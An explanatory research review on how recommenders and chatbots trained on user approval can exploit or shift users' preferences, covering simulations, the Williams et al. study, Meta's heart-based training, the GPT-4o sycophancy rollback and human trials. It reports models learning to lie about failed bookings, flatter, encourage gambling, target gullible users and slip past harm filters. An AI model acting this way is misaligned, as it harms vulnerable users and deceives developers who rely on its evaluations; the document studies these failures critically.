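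A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most-clicked source, earned similar rewards, so the gain from tampering was small. Yet the algorithm kept learning to tamper when Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training. This is some reason to worry about larger systems, though the simulation had only three sources and used a simpler algorithm than platforms would. The researchers chose that algorithm because it is guaranteed to approach the best policy with enough training.

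### Short planning and long-term targets

A system that ranks posts by the chance of an immediate reaction, as X's feed does, doesn't look thirty recommendations ahead. If converting Bob increases the reward only from the third step, a system trained one step at a time should never learn to convert him. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that every feed is changing its users, but it doesn't apply to clickbait, which is rewarded immediately.

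Some video platforms have also trained on longer-term outcomes. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube was optimising watch time over a whole session in 2016 and explored longer horizons in 2019. They also cite a 2023 paper by Cai and colleagues on using reinforcement learning to improve user retention in a very large short-video service. Retention measures whether people come back, so the reward for a video can arrive long after it ends. These examples show that platforms have pursued long-term targets, but not that the resulting systems changed anyone's preferences to reach them.

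A long-term target can matter even if the system never plans a sequence of recommendations. If a recommender ranks videos by predicted watch time for the rest of the session, the prediction for each video includes what the user will do after watching it. Engineers deploy the system, collect new data, refit the predictions and deploy it again. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this cycle leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session.

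This can happen with Bob's numbers. Suppose a session has three steps, and the first version of the system acts at random. Engineers use its logs to predict the total reward for the rest of the session after each action, given the step and Bob's state. The second version picks the action with the higher prediction. The engineers then refit the predictions to the second version's logs, which include a few sessions where it exposed Bob at the start by chance.

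| Predictions fitted to | Total if it first leaves Bob alone | Total if it first exposes him |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (random choices) | -57.5 | -122.5 |
| Version 2 | 30 | 100 |

Version 2 leaves natural Bob alone. In version 1's logs, showing him conspiracy theories at the start scores very badly, because the random choices that follow often don't give the new believer the conspiracy theories he now wants. But those logs also contain sessions where Bob is already a believer, and from them version 2 learns to keep showing him conspiracy theories. Once it does that reliably, converting him at the start becomes worth 100, so version 3 converts him. Version 3 therefore carries out a three-step strategy, even though each version only picks the option with the highest number.

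In real systems, predictions contain errors, users and content change between updates, and engineers often filter or rearrange the results to add variety. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet studied how much these factors weaken the effect. The strategy is also limited to what the metric measures. A system rewarded for watch time within a session gets no reward for changing a user in a way that only increases viewing next month.

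### Selection without planning

Influence can benefit even learners trained only on immediate rewards, if a separate process selects among them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a small game in which a learner either cooperates or defects each round. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages -0.5.

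They trained the learners to maximise only the current round's reward, so defecting should always win. With ordinary training it almost always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as how fast they learn. With large populations, cooperation often took over. Learners that happened to cooperate benefited from their own cooperation in earlier rounds, so they scored well and the procedure copied them. For a recommender, cooperating would mean accepting fewer clicks today in exchange for a user who clicks more tomorrow.

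Cooperation spread even when the selection procedure compared learners on a single round instead of many. A learner that cooperates in this round probably cooperated in the last one too, so its current score already includes the benefit. Cooperation also persisted without any selection. In three of five runs, a version of Q-learning that ignored future rewards kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time, because its estimates credited cooperation with rewards that came from the previous round.

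Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender trained to predict clicks. Showing a type of article to one type of user increased that group's interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The recommender could therefore make clicks easier to predict by changing what users liked or by driving some of them away. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also changed the audience and its interests faster, and changed the interests more overall. Across 20 trials, it produced more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The simulation's rules built in these changes, so the results show that the selection in population-based training can increase them, but not that they occur on news sites.

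Companies carry out a slower kind of selection when they test several versions of a recommender and keep the one that performs best. Suppose two versions both rank posts by the chance of an immediate click, but version B happens to show slightly more angry commentary. After two months, its users have come to like it more and click 2% more. The company keeps B and builds the next version from it. The test has rewarded a change in users that neither the software nor the engineers predicted.

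Selecting for changes in users requires versions of a system that differ in how they change people, and a test that can detect the result. A large platform can assign a million people to each version, so it can select for shifts too small for most published experiments to detect, provided the shifts affect its metrics.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the advantage by rotating learners between environments, so that each one inherited the effects of another's choices. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game but did not work well in the news simulation. A platform could use a similar rotation to check whether version B had changed its users. At the end of the test, it could move some of them to version A and compare them with people who had used A throughout. If B was only better at finding posts, the two groups should soon click at the same rate. If the people who were moved keep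 clicking more, especially on angry commentary, B has probably changed them.

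## Language models trained on users' approval

A chatbot company can test several versions and keep the one users like best. It can also train the model directly on users' reactions. Unlike the annotators in ordinary RLHF, a user who presses thumbs-up has often just told the model about her job, her worries and what she hopes to hear. Her feedback is free and comes from the person the developer wants to please, but it also lets the model learn which answers win approval from which people.

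Training on approval can go wrong in two ways. An assistant may serve a preference that the user would reject on reflection, for instance by telling a man who is trying to quit smoking that one cigarette won't hurt. Or it may change what the user wants into something easier to serve, as when a recommender leads a user to believe in conspiracy theories. Approval goes up in both cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to know what the user wanted beforehand. Most experiments on language models end too soon to detect a change in what users want.

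### Four situations with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and repeated a four-step cycle:

1. The current model talks to a batch of simulated users.
2. Another language model plays each user and rates the answers from 1 to 10.
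3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest are dropped.
4. Training makes answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second less likely, and the updated model starts the next round.

With 160 conversations, this leaves ten good examples and ten bad ones. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), can learn from single answers marked good or bad, as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do. The researchers repeated the cycle in four kinds of situation until the ratings stopped rising.

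| Situation | What the user brings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A temptation, such as gambling or drinking | To encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | A request for a ticket, when the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Action-advice | Doubt about whether to try something risky | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political-questions | A question that reveals the user's views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

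Before training, the model behaved well in most conversations, although it already tended to agree with users about politics and gave some bad advice about risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy-style conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called this a temporary loan and advised her how to avoid being noticed.

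In therapy-talk and political-questions, the user already has the wish or opinion, and the conversation ends after one answer. The model gains nothing by changing what the user will want later, so these results mainly show it serving preferences that the user might disown. Action-advice comes closer to changing a preference, because the user is undecided and the advice sways the decision. If the simulated user takes the risk, they enjoy it, and the model's later answers get higher ratings. In booking-assistance, a false claim of success changes only what the user believes, but talking the user out of the trip replaces a desire the model can't satisfy with one it can.

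Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming". They avoid the word "tampering" because it suggests deeper and more lasting changes to people, such as changes in their preferences or values.

### Singling out the vulnerable

Not everyone rewards a therapist for encouraging their drinking, so the researchers repeated therapy-talk with a mixture of users. Some had profiles describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and approved of encouragement. The others had profiles describing them as independent and approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else properly.

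Some invented ratings show why this pays. Suppose gullible users give encouragement a 9 and caution a 5, while everyone else gives encouragement a 2 and caution an 8. With 2% gullible users, the average ratings are:

- 7.94 for cautioning everyone
- 2.14 for encouraging everyone
- 8.02 for encouraging only the gullible

Selective encouragement wins, but by so little that a developer watching the average would hardly notice anything had changed.

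The model also has to recognise the gullible users. With these ratings, encouraging someone is worthwhile only if the chance that they are gullible exceeds 60%. If half of all users are gullible, a clue that is 1.5 times as common among them as among other users reaches that threshold. If only 2% are gullible, the clue must be about 74 times as common. The profiles in the 2% experiment provided very strong clues.

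Further experiments used other clues and divided users evenly between the two kinds. When the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the model learned to target users who liked red. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to work out each user's type from the conversation, 75% of conversations with exploitable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. These experiments show that a model can target exploitable users even when their profiles don't mention gullibility, but they don't show that it would find a 2% minority from faint clues, which is probably the more realistic case.

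### Why safety data and filters helped only partly

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce harmful behaviour by mixing publicly available safety datasets into every training round. These made up as much as 75% of the training data, but harmful behaviour in therapy-talk fell only slightly. This is likely because a model can learn to answer the safety examples well while still encouraging the users who reward encouragement.

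They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the removed conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced harm, but none worked best in every situation.

In the booking-assistance task, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from wanting to book, for instance by bringing up the weather at their destination. The filter had information showing that the booking tool had failed, and instructions saying that hiding such errors was deceptive, but it still missed much of this nudging.

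The filter failed differently in therapy-talk. It removed the worst conversations, and the borderline ones that remained were much milder than the model's usual answers, but training on them still made the model harmful. If users reward encouragement, the best-rated conversations that pass a filter will tend to be those just inside its limit, and a model trained to produce more of them can exceed that limit.

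Standard tests for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) and for toxic language often showed no deterioration. In the 2% experiment, the scores were no different from the original model's, which isn't surprising because the tests included none of the users the model had learned to target. Adding safety data even improved the scores, which could falsely reassure a developer whose model was still encouraging gamblers. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user.

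### How far the result carries over

Because the users were simulated, the study shows what can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. The researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable by making the booking tool always fail and having risky actions lead to pleasant experiences. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion, but these are still small compared with leading assistants. Training over conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer planning makes manipulation worse.

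In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the four situations, leaving out the bookings. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and made half of the simulated users exploitable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the rest.

Models again learned to target exploitable users, but the effect of model size depended on the situation. Larger models targeted these users less in therapy-talk, where the rank correlation between size and harm was -0.84 (on a scale from -1 to 1). They targeted them more in action-advice and political-questions, where the correlations were 0.81 and 0.72.

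The framing explains much of this reversal. The therapy-talk prompt told the model that it was a therapist and described the user as vulnerable, while in action-advice the model had to infer from the user's writing style that she wanted validation. Telling the action-advice model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. When the researchers also explicitly described the user as vulnerable and removed the stylistic clues, the results came close to those for therapy-talk. Larger models seem to be better both at responding to an explicit reason for caution and at exploiting a subtle hint.

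Safety training also gave more protection here than in the 2024 experiments. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative in therapy-talk as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. Different training methods may explain why safety training helped more here. Williams and colleagues kept the ten best of 160 conversations, so one unusual harmful answer could enter the training data if a user strongly approved of it. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same message, so training could only reinforce answers the model already produced fairly often.

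The newer study therefore supports the claim that training on users' approval can make a model treat exploitable users worse, but it is also evidence that this doesn't happen reliably across models and training methods. It didn't retest the 2% result, and it too relied on simulated users.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training at Meta that used feedback from real users. People using the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, and they do this for about 0.1% of answers. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the probability that an answer would receive a heart. They deliberately over-represented answers with hearts, which made up 10% of the examples.

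They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They tested each version on live users, over at least a million messages.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.72% |
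| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | -4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | -16% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise from such a low rate amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the model's tone became more cheerful.

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, and the aggressive version did so repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

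This is more a case of misreading approval than of serving a preference that users would disown. People gave hearts to conversations that had ended well, and the model learned to end conversations. The cheerful tone is harder to judge, because users may have liked it. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. But that is a correlation, and people who already enjoy a chatbot may both give more hearts and keep using it. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone's preferences changed.

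### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

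In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

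Adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings can teach a model to flatter even if nobody intends it. Suppose the main reward signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the predicted thumbs-up ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The main signal alone would favour the candid answer. If the ratings make up 40% of the total, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training will favour flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave each reward.

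The new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the model, as one would expect if it had learned to please them. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

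The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an opt-in early trial and more choice for users over the model's personality. In the first account, it said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but, as with YouTube's move away from clicks, a longer-term target can also reward influence that takes longer to work.

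Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, argued that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

OpenAI's accounts are good evidence that a system trained partly on approval can serve wishes that people would disown, such as a wish to hear that an impulsive plan is brilliant. The accounts include no measurements of users' preferences before and after the update, so they don't establish that the model changed those preferences.

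OpenAI and Meta have described training models on live user reactions. Williams and colleagues also cite earlier reports of chatbot makers retraining on user feedback, including an interview with the head of Replika, which makes companion chatbots, and a 2023 paper by Irvine and colleagues on rewarding chatbots for engagement. All these accounts date from 2025 or earlier, and they don't include how much weight the companies give user reactions when training their current models. Methods that learn from users' follow-up messages could allow such training even without feedback buttons.

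### Agreement in ordinary preference data

Language models already agreed with users too readily before OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants and suggested that human preference data might be a cause, since annotators may reward agreement.

Researchers at Meta tested this explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). Agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophantic, so they separated the cases by whether the user's claim was sound. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user. The researchers then took the share of pairs in which people had chosen the answer that agreed more and subtracted the share in which they had chosen the one that agreed less.

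| Dataset | People choosing | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | -2.3 |

People favour agreement, but the overall preference is modest. In two of the three datasets, it was stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, with Chatbot Arena the worrying exception. Chatbot Arena's voters are also the most similar of the three groups to ordinary users giving a thumbs up or down, though the datasets differ in other ways, including which conversations they contain.

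A modest preference for agreeable answers can matter once a model trains on it. In HH-RLHF, people chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Leaving out ties, the odds favor the more agreeable answer by about 1.4 to 1, which is a score gap of about 0.35 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If nothing else differed, every agreeable answer would get this bonus, whether or not the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the human choices in these datasets, so they didn't measure the bonus's effect.

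The researchers measured how a similar pressure grows when an AI judge supplies the reward. They asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model with rules that either emphasised or suppressed one of 20 values. After ten training steps, emphasising the values produced 0.34 percentage points more unwarranted agreement than suppressing them. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points (39.9% compared with 36.9%). The researchers had picked these values because the values seemed likely to cause problems. When they tested 20 values chosen at random, emphasising some increased unwarranted agreement and emphasising others reduced it.

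Training on approval may not fully explain why models agree with users. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models adjust to whatever information is in their context, including a user's opinion. When a prompt contained both the user's belief and a contradictory claim from an apparently reliable source, models more often agreed with the source. A model that had only learned to please users should have agreed with the user more often. If this is right, training a model to resist users' opinions could also make it worse at using information they supply.

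### When the assistant knows the user

Stored information about a user gives a model more to agree with. In its second account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later looked for a broad effect in 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama. They wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented people, each designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't. Each model answered with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person.

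Placing the matching profile directly before the message raised unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and coding slightly reduced agreement. When such a conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile's effect fell to 3.9 points.

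How an assistant stores information from past chats can also affect sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared giving a model a user's chat history with giving it short memories extracted from that history, using the same instructions. On science questions, the sycophancy rate was 2.4% with the history and 3.9% with the memories. On moral questions, the rate rose from 21.4% with the history to 31.2% with the memories. The researchers suspected that the memories lost important detail, but compressing the text more heavily did not consistently increase sycophancy.

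*PersistBench* (2026) identifies three kinds of memory that can mislead a model: a strong belief, a preference tied to the user's identity, and a claim to expertise. Expertise is the hardest to handle. An assistant that knows its user is a nurse has some reason to trust her about dressing a wound but little reason to trust her about tax law.

These experiments used prepared profiles and histories, and none followed a real person whose views might change. They show models agreeing when they shouldn't, which can serve a wish for validation that the user would reject. A real user and assistant can keep talking. For example, Alice's assistant might store "Alice thinks her diet is fine" and agree with her the next time she mentions it. She may then become more certain and say so again, and the assistant may store a stronger version. The assistant could then be changing what she wants as well as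 serving it.

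## What conversations with assistants do to users' wants and judgements

Measuring how an assistant affects people requires experiments on people, because simulated users have no lives outside the experiment. Researchers published several such experiments in 2025 and 2026, mostly with paid volunteers who talked to a chatbot for between a few minutes and a month. Few of these experiments measured preferences directly. A participant may come away more certain that she was right, more attached to the chatbot or in a better mood. These changes are not preferences, though they could affect what she wants next.

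### Who was right in a quarrel

People who ask an assistant about a quarrel usually give only their own side, and models tend to take that side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

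The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person whom Reddit readers had blamed and read a single reply, which either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with those readers. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Afterwards, participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

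| Experiment | People | Effect of sycophancy on feeling "in the right" (7-point scale) | Effect on willingness to make amends (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | -1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | -1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | -0.49 |

Neither the style of the reply nor its supposed author had a detectable effect on these two ratings, so telling people that advice comes from an AI would probably not protect them from its flattery.

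People's willingness to apologise depends partly on their preferences and partly on who they believe was at fault. Someone who has refused to apologise to her sister may want to after hearing her sister's side. The ratings also record what people intended just after reading a reply or finishing a chat, and many may have reconsidered by the next morning.

The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. In the imagined conflicts, the other group read a reply telling them they were in the wrong, so the gap between the groups combines the effects of endorsement and criticism. If people would have rated themselves 4 with no reply, 5 after endorsement and 3 after criticism, endorsement would account for only one point of the 2-point gap.

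Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic model did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason to suspect that criticism produced part of the larger effects in Cheng and colleagues' study.

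Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, which is the clearest preference in this research. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants rated the sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality in both experiments run by then.

### Where people take their problems

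Ibrahim and colleagues studied whether repeated flattery from a chatbot changes how people see their friends, who can disagree with them. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters such as relationships and habits with it every other day for three weeks.

Participants in the chatbot groups rated how inclined they were to seek advice from the chatbot and from close friends and family. They still favoured friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks. These ratings come fairly close to measuring a changed preference, because they concern whom people would choose to ask.

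The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its social life (5.51 points, compared with 5.70), although it spent no less time with other people. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues think people came to judge their friends against the chatbot. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. That fits the explanation, but the researchers could not randomly assign how understood people felt, so something else about the sycophantic chatbot might have affected both the gap and satisfaction.

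In a shorter experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the models and then thought about raising it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic model expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand, and felt less need to talk about it further. People may not want a second conversation after a satisfying first one, but if they skip it, they miss the chance for a friend to tell them they are being unfair.

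Another 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, mostly because they felt that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The conversations were short, so these choices are better evidence of the tastes people bring to a chatbot than of any taste the chatbot creates.

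### Wanting a companion without benefiting from it

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot that tries to befriend its users can separate liking from wanting.

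Researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adding multiples of a vector to its internal activations, much as UPSHIFT does. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in a continuing relationship. A representative sample of 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

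| Rating out of 100 | Average difference, warm versus cold versions | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Difference shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Difference grew |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

People who talked to the warm versions felt slightly better right after a conversation, though this advantage faded too. After four weeks, their emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and social health (loneliness and social connection) were no different from those of people who talked to the cold versions. On average, then, how much people wanted the chatbot did not match how much they benefited from it. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would also have overestimated how much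 people would enjoy the warm versions a month later.

The difference in participants' wish for future companionship is the best evidence here of an induced preference shift. Participants also stated this wish before the trial, so the researchers could adjust for what each person wanted at the start, and because assignment was random, the version of the chatbot probably caused the difference. But one version was made deliberately cold, which may have put some people off AI companions. The trial therefore shows that the two kinds of chatbot lead to different wants, but not how far each one moves people from what they would have wanted with no chatbot.

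A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the questions again a month later. The version they used had no detectable effect on their wish for companionship. Repeated conversations seem to matter, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

The sadness is harder to interpret. It rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly be the kind people feel at the end of a holiday. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, about twice the rate among people who had had only one conversation.

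Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness at parting had risen or fallen. Liking fell while sadness grew in 23% of them, a pattern the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. That percentage alone is weak evidence, because random changes in two unrelated ratings would put about a quarter of people in each of the four groups. The comparison between versions is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the warm version also discussed personal matters.

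The moderately warm version had the strongest effects on attachment, and the warmest one put people off. On the scale where 0 is unaltered Llama and 1 is the warmest version, the moderately warm version was at 0.5, and the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28.

People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. When Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had one conversation, the policy group appeared to have improved and the personal group to have stayed the same. Talking about their feelings may therefore have done people little harm beyond taking time they could have spent on something more useful.

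### How much personalisation adds

Giving the chatbot memory made little difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. It led people to see the chatbot as somewhat more of a friend but had no detectable effect on how engaging they found it or on their health. This is surprising if one expects an assistant that knows more about its user to have more influence.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial focused on personalisation. It analyses data from 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the chatbot received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations. In another, it received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about the participant's personality, life events and hobbies. In the control group, it started each session with no information about the participant.

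With each session, all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and rated it more competent and useful. Neither kind of personalisation detectably changed how fast these ratings rose. People in every group also became more accepting of others seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure explains these changes better than personalisation does.

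The study's evidence about personalisation is stronger than its evidence about exposure, because the researchers randomly assigned only personalisation. Everyone used a chatbot on all five days, so there was no comparison group without one. This makes it hard to tell how much of the rise came from the conversations and how much from growing used to the study and its questions. The analysis also left out people who quit, who may have been the ones the chatbot annoyed.

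After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the control group. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know users before they have got to know it. This can't fully explain the result for the memory group, because its chatbot had nothing to remember yet. But that chatbot did have the same instructions to personalise its answers, which may have changed how it gave advice.

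Over the five days, the rate at which participants revealed personal information grew faster with the chatbot that had memory. They did not report being more open with it, so questionnaires alone would have missed this difference.

The kind of personalisation also seemed to affect how people felt about human advisers. The control and memory groups became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, but the questionnaire group did not. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot working from a file of facts feels more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend, but the trial did not test this explanation.

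A 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, as described by Akbulut and colleagues, also found that tailoring had a small effect compared with the size of the model, how its developers had trained it and which rhetorical strategy it used. The study tried several ways of fitting a chatbot's arguments to a person's demographics or initial opinion, including instructions, extra training and a personalised reward model. Akbulut and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were clearly more persuasive than generic ones, and raised the amount people were willing to pay or donate.

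The difference may arise because a generic advertisement is the same for everyone, while a chatbot with no stored information still responds to each message. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the chatbots kept no memory between conversations, yet participants with the sycophantic one felt increasingly understood by it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold version did. Stored facts may add little once a chatbot gives people the impression that it knows them.

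Hackenburg and colleagues measured political opinions, which mix beliefs about the world with preferences about policy. Someone who comes to support a carbon tax may have learned that it would cost her less than she thought, or may have started to care more about the climate. A single rating of her support can't show which.

### Handing over the decision

A user who asks "Should I take this job?" hands some of the decision to the model, while one who asks "What are some ways to think about this job offer?" keeps it. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) say that people treat the model as an oracle when they ask it for a verdict on a personal matter. They include requests for an interpretation ("Is she upset with me?"), a moral judgement, a decision, or a finished message to send.

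To see how common this is, they asked people to donate their ChatGPT or Claude histories and used a language model to classify them. The 52 donors had sent 140,834 messages between December 2022 and August 2026. The proportion of oracle requests rose fairly steadily over that time, while requests for a range of options became less common.

Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent kind of request. Asking for a decision was the most common kind overall, but it came fourth in their estimates. After seeing the analysis, 23 said they used AI more than they would like and 25 said about the right amount. Nineteen said they intended to rely on it less in this way. One felt "a little gross" about having asked what to do so often.

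This looks like a gap between what people choose and what they would endorse on reflection, as with the party guest and the potato chips. But the display may have encouraged the discomfort. Its plain-language labels for the two kinds of request were "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of a high score on the first. People who ask for a verdict also don't always follow it. Some dislike the answer and learn from this what they wanted all along.

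In an experiment on why people ask in this way, Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision they were unsure about, either with an AI or with someone they believed to be another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. An AI also played the human and may have answered differently in that role, so people's beliefs about their partner may not explain the whole difference.

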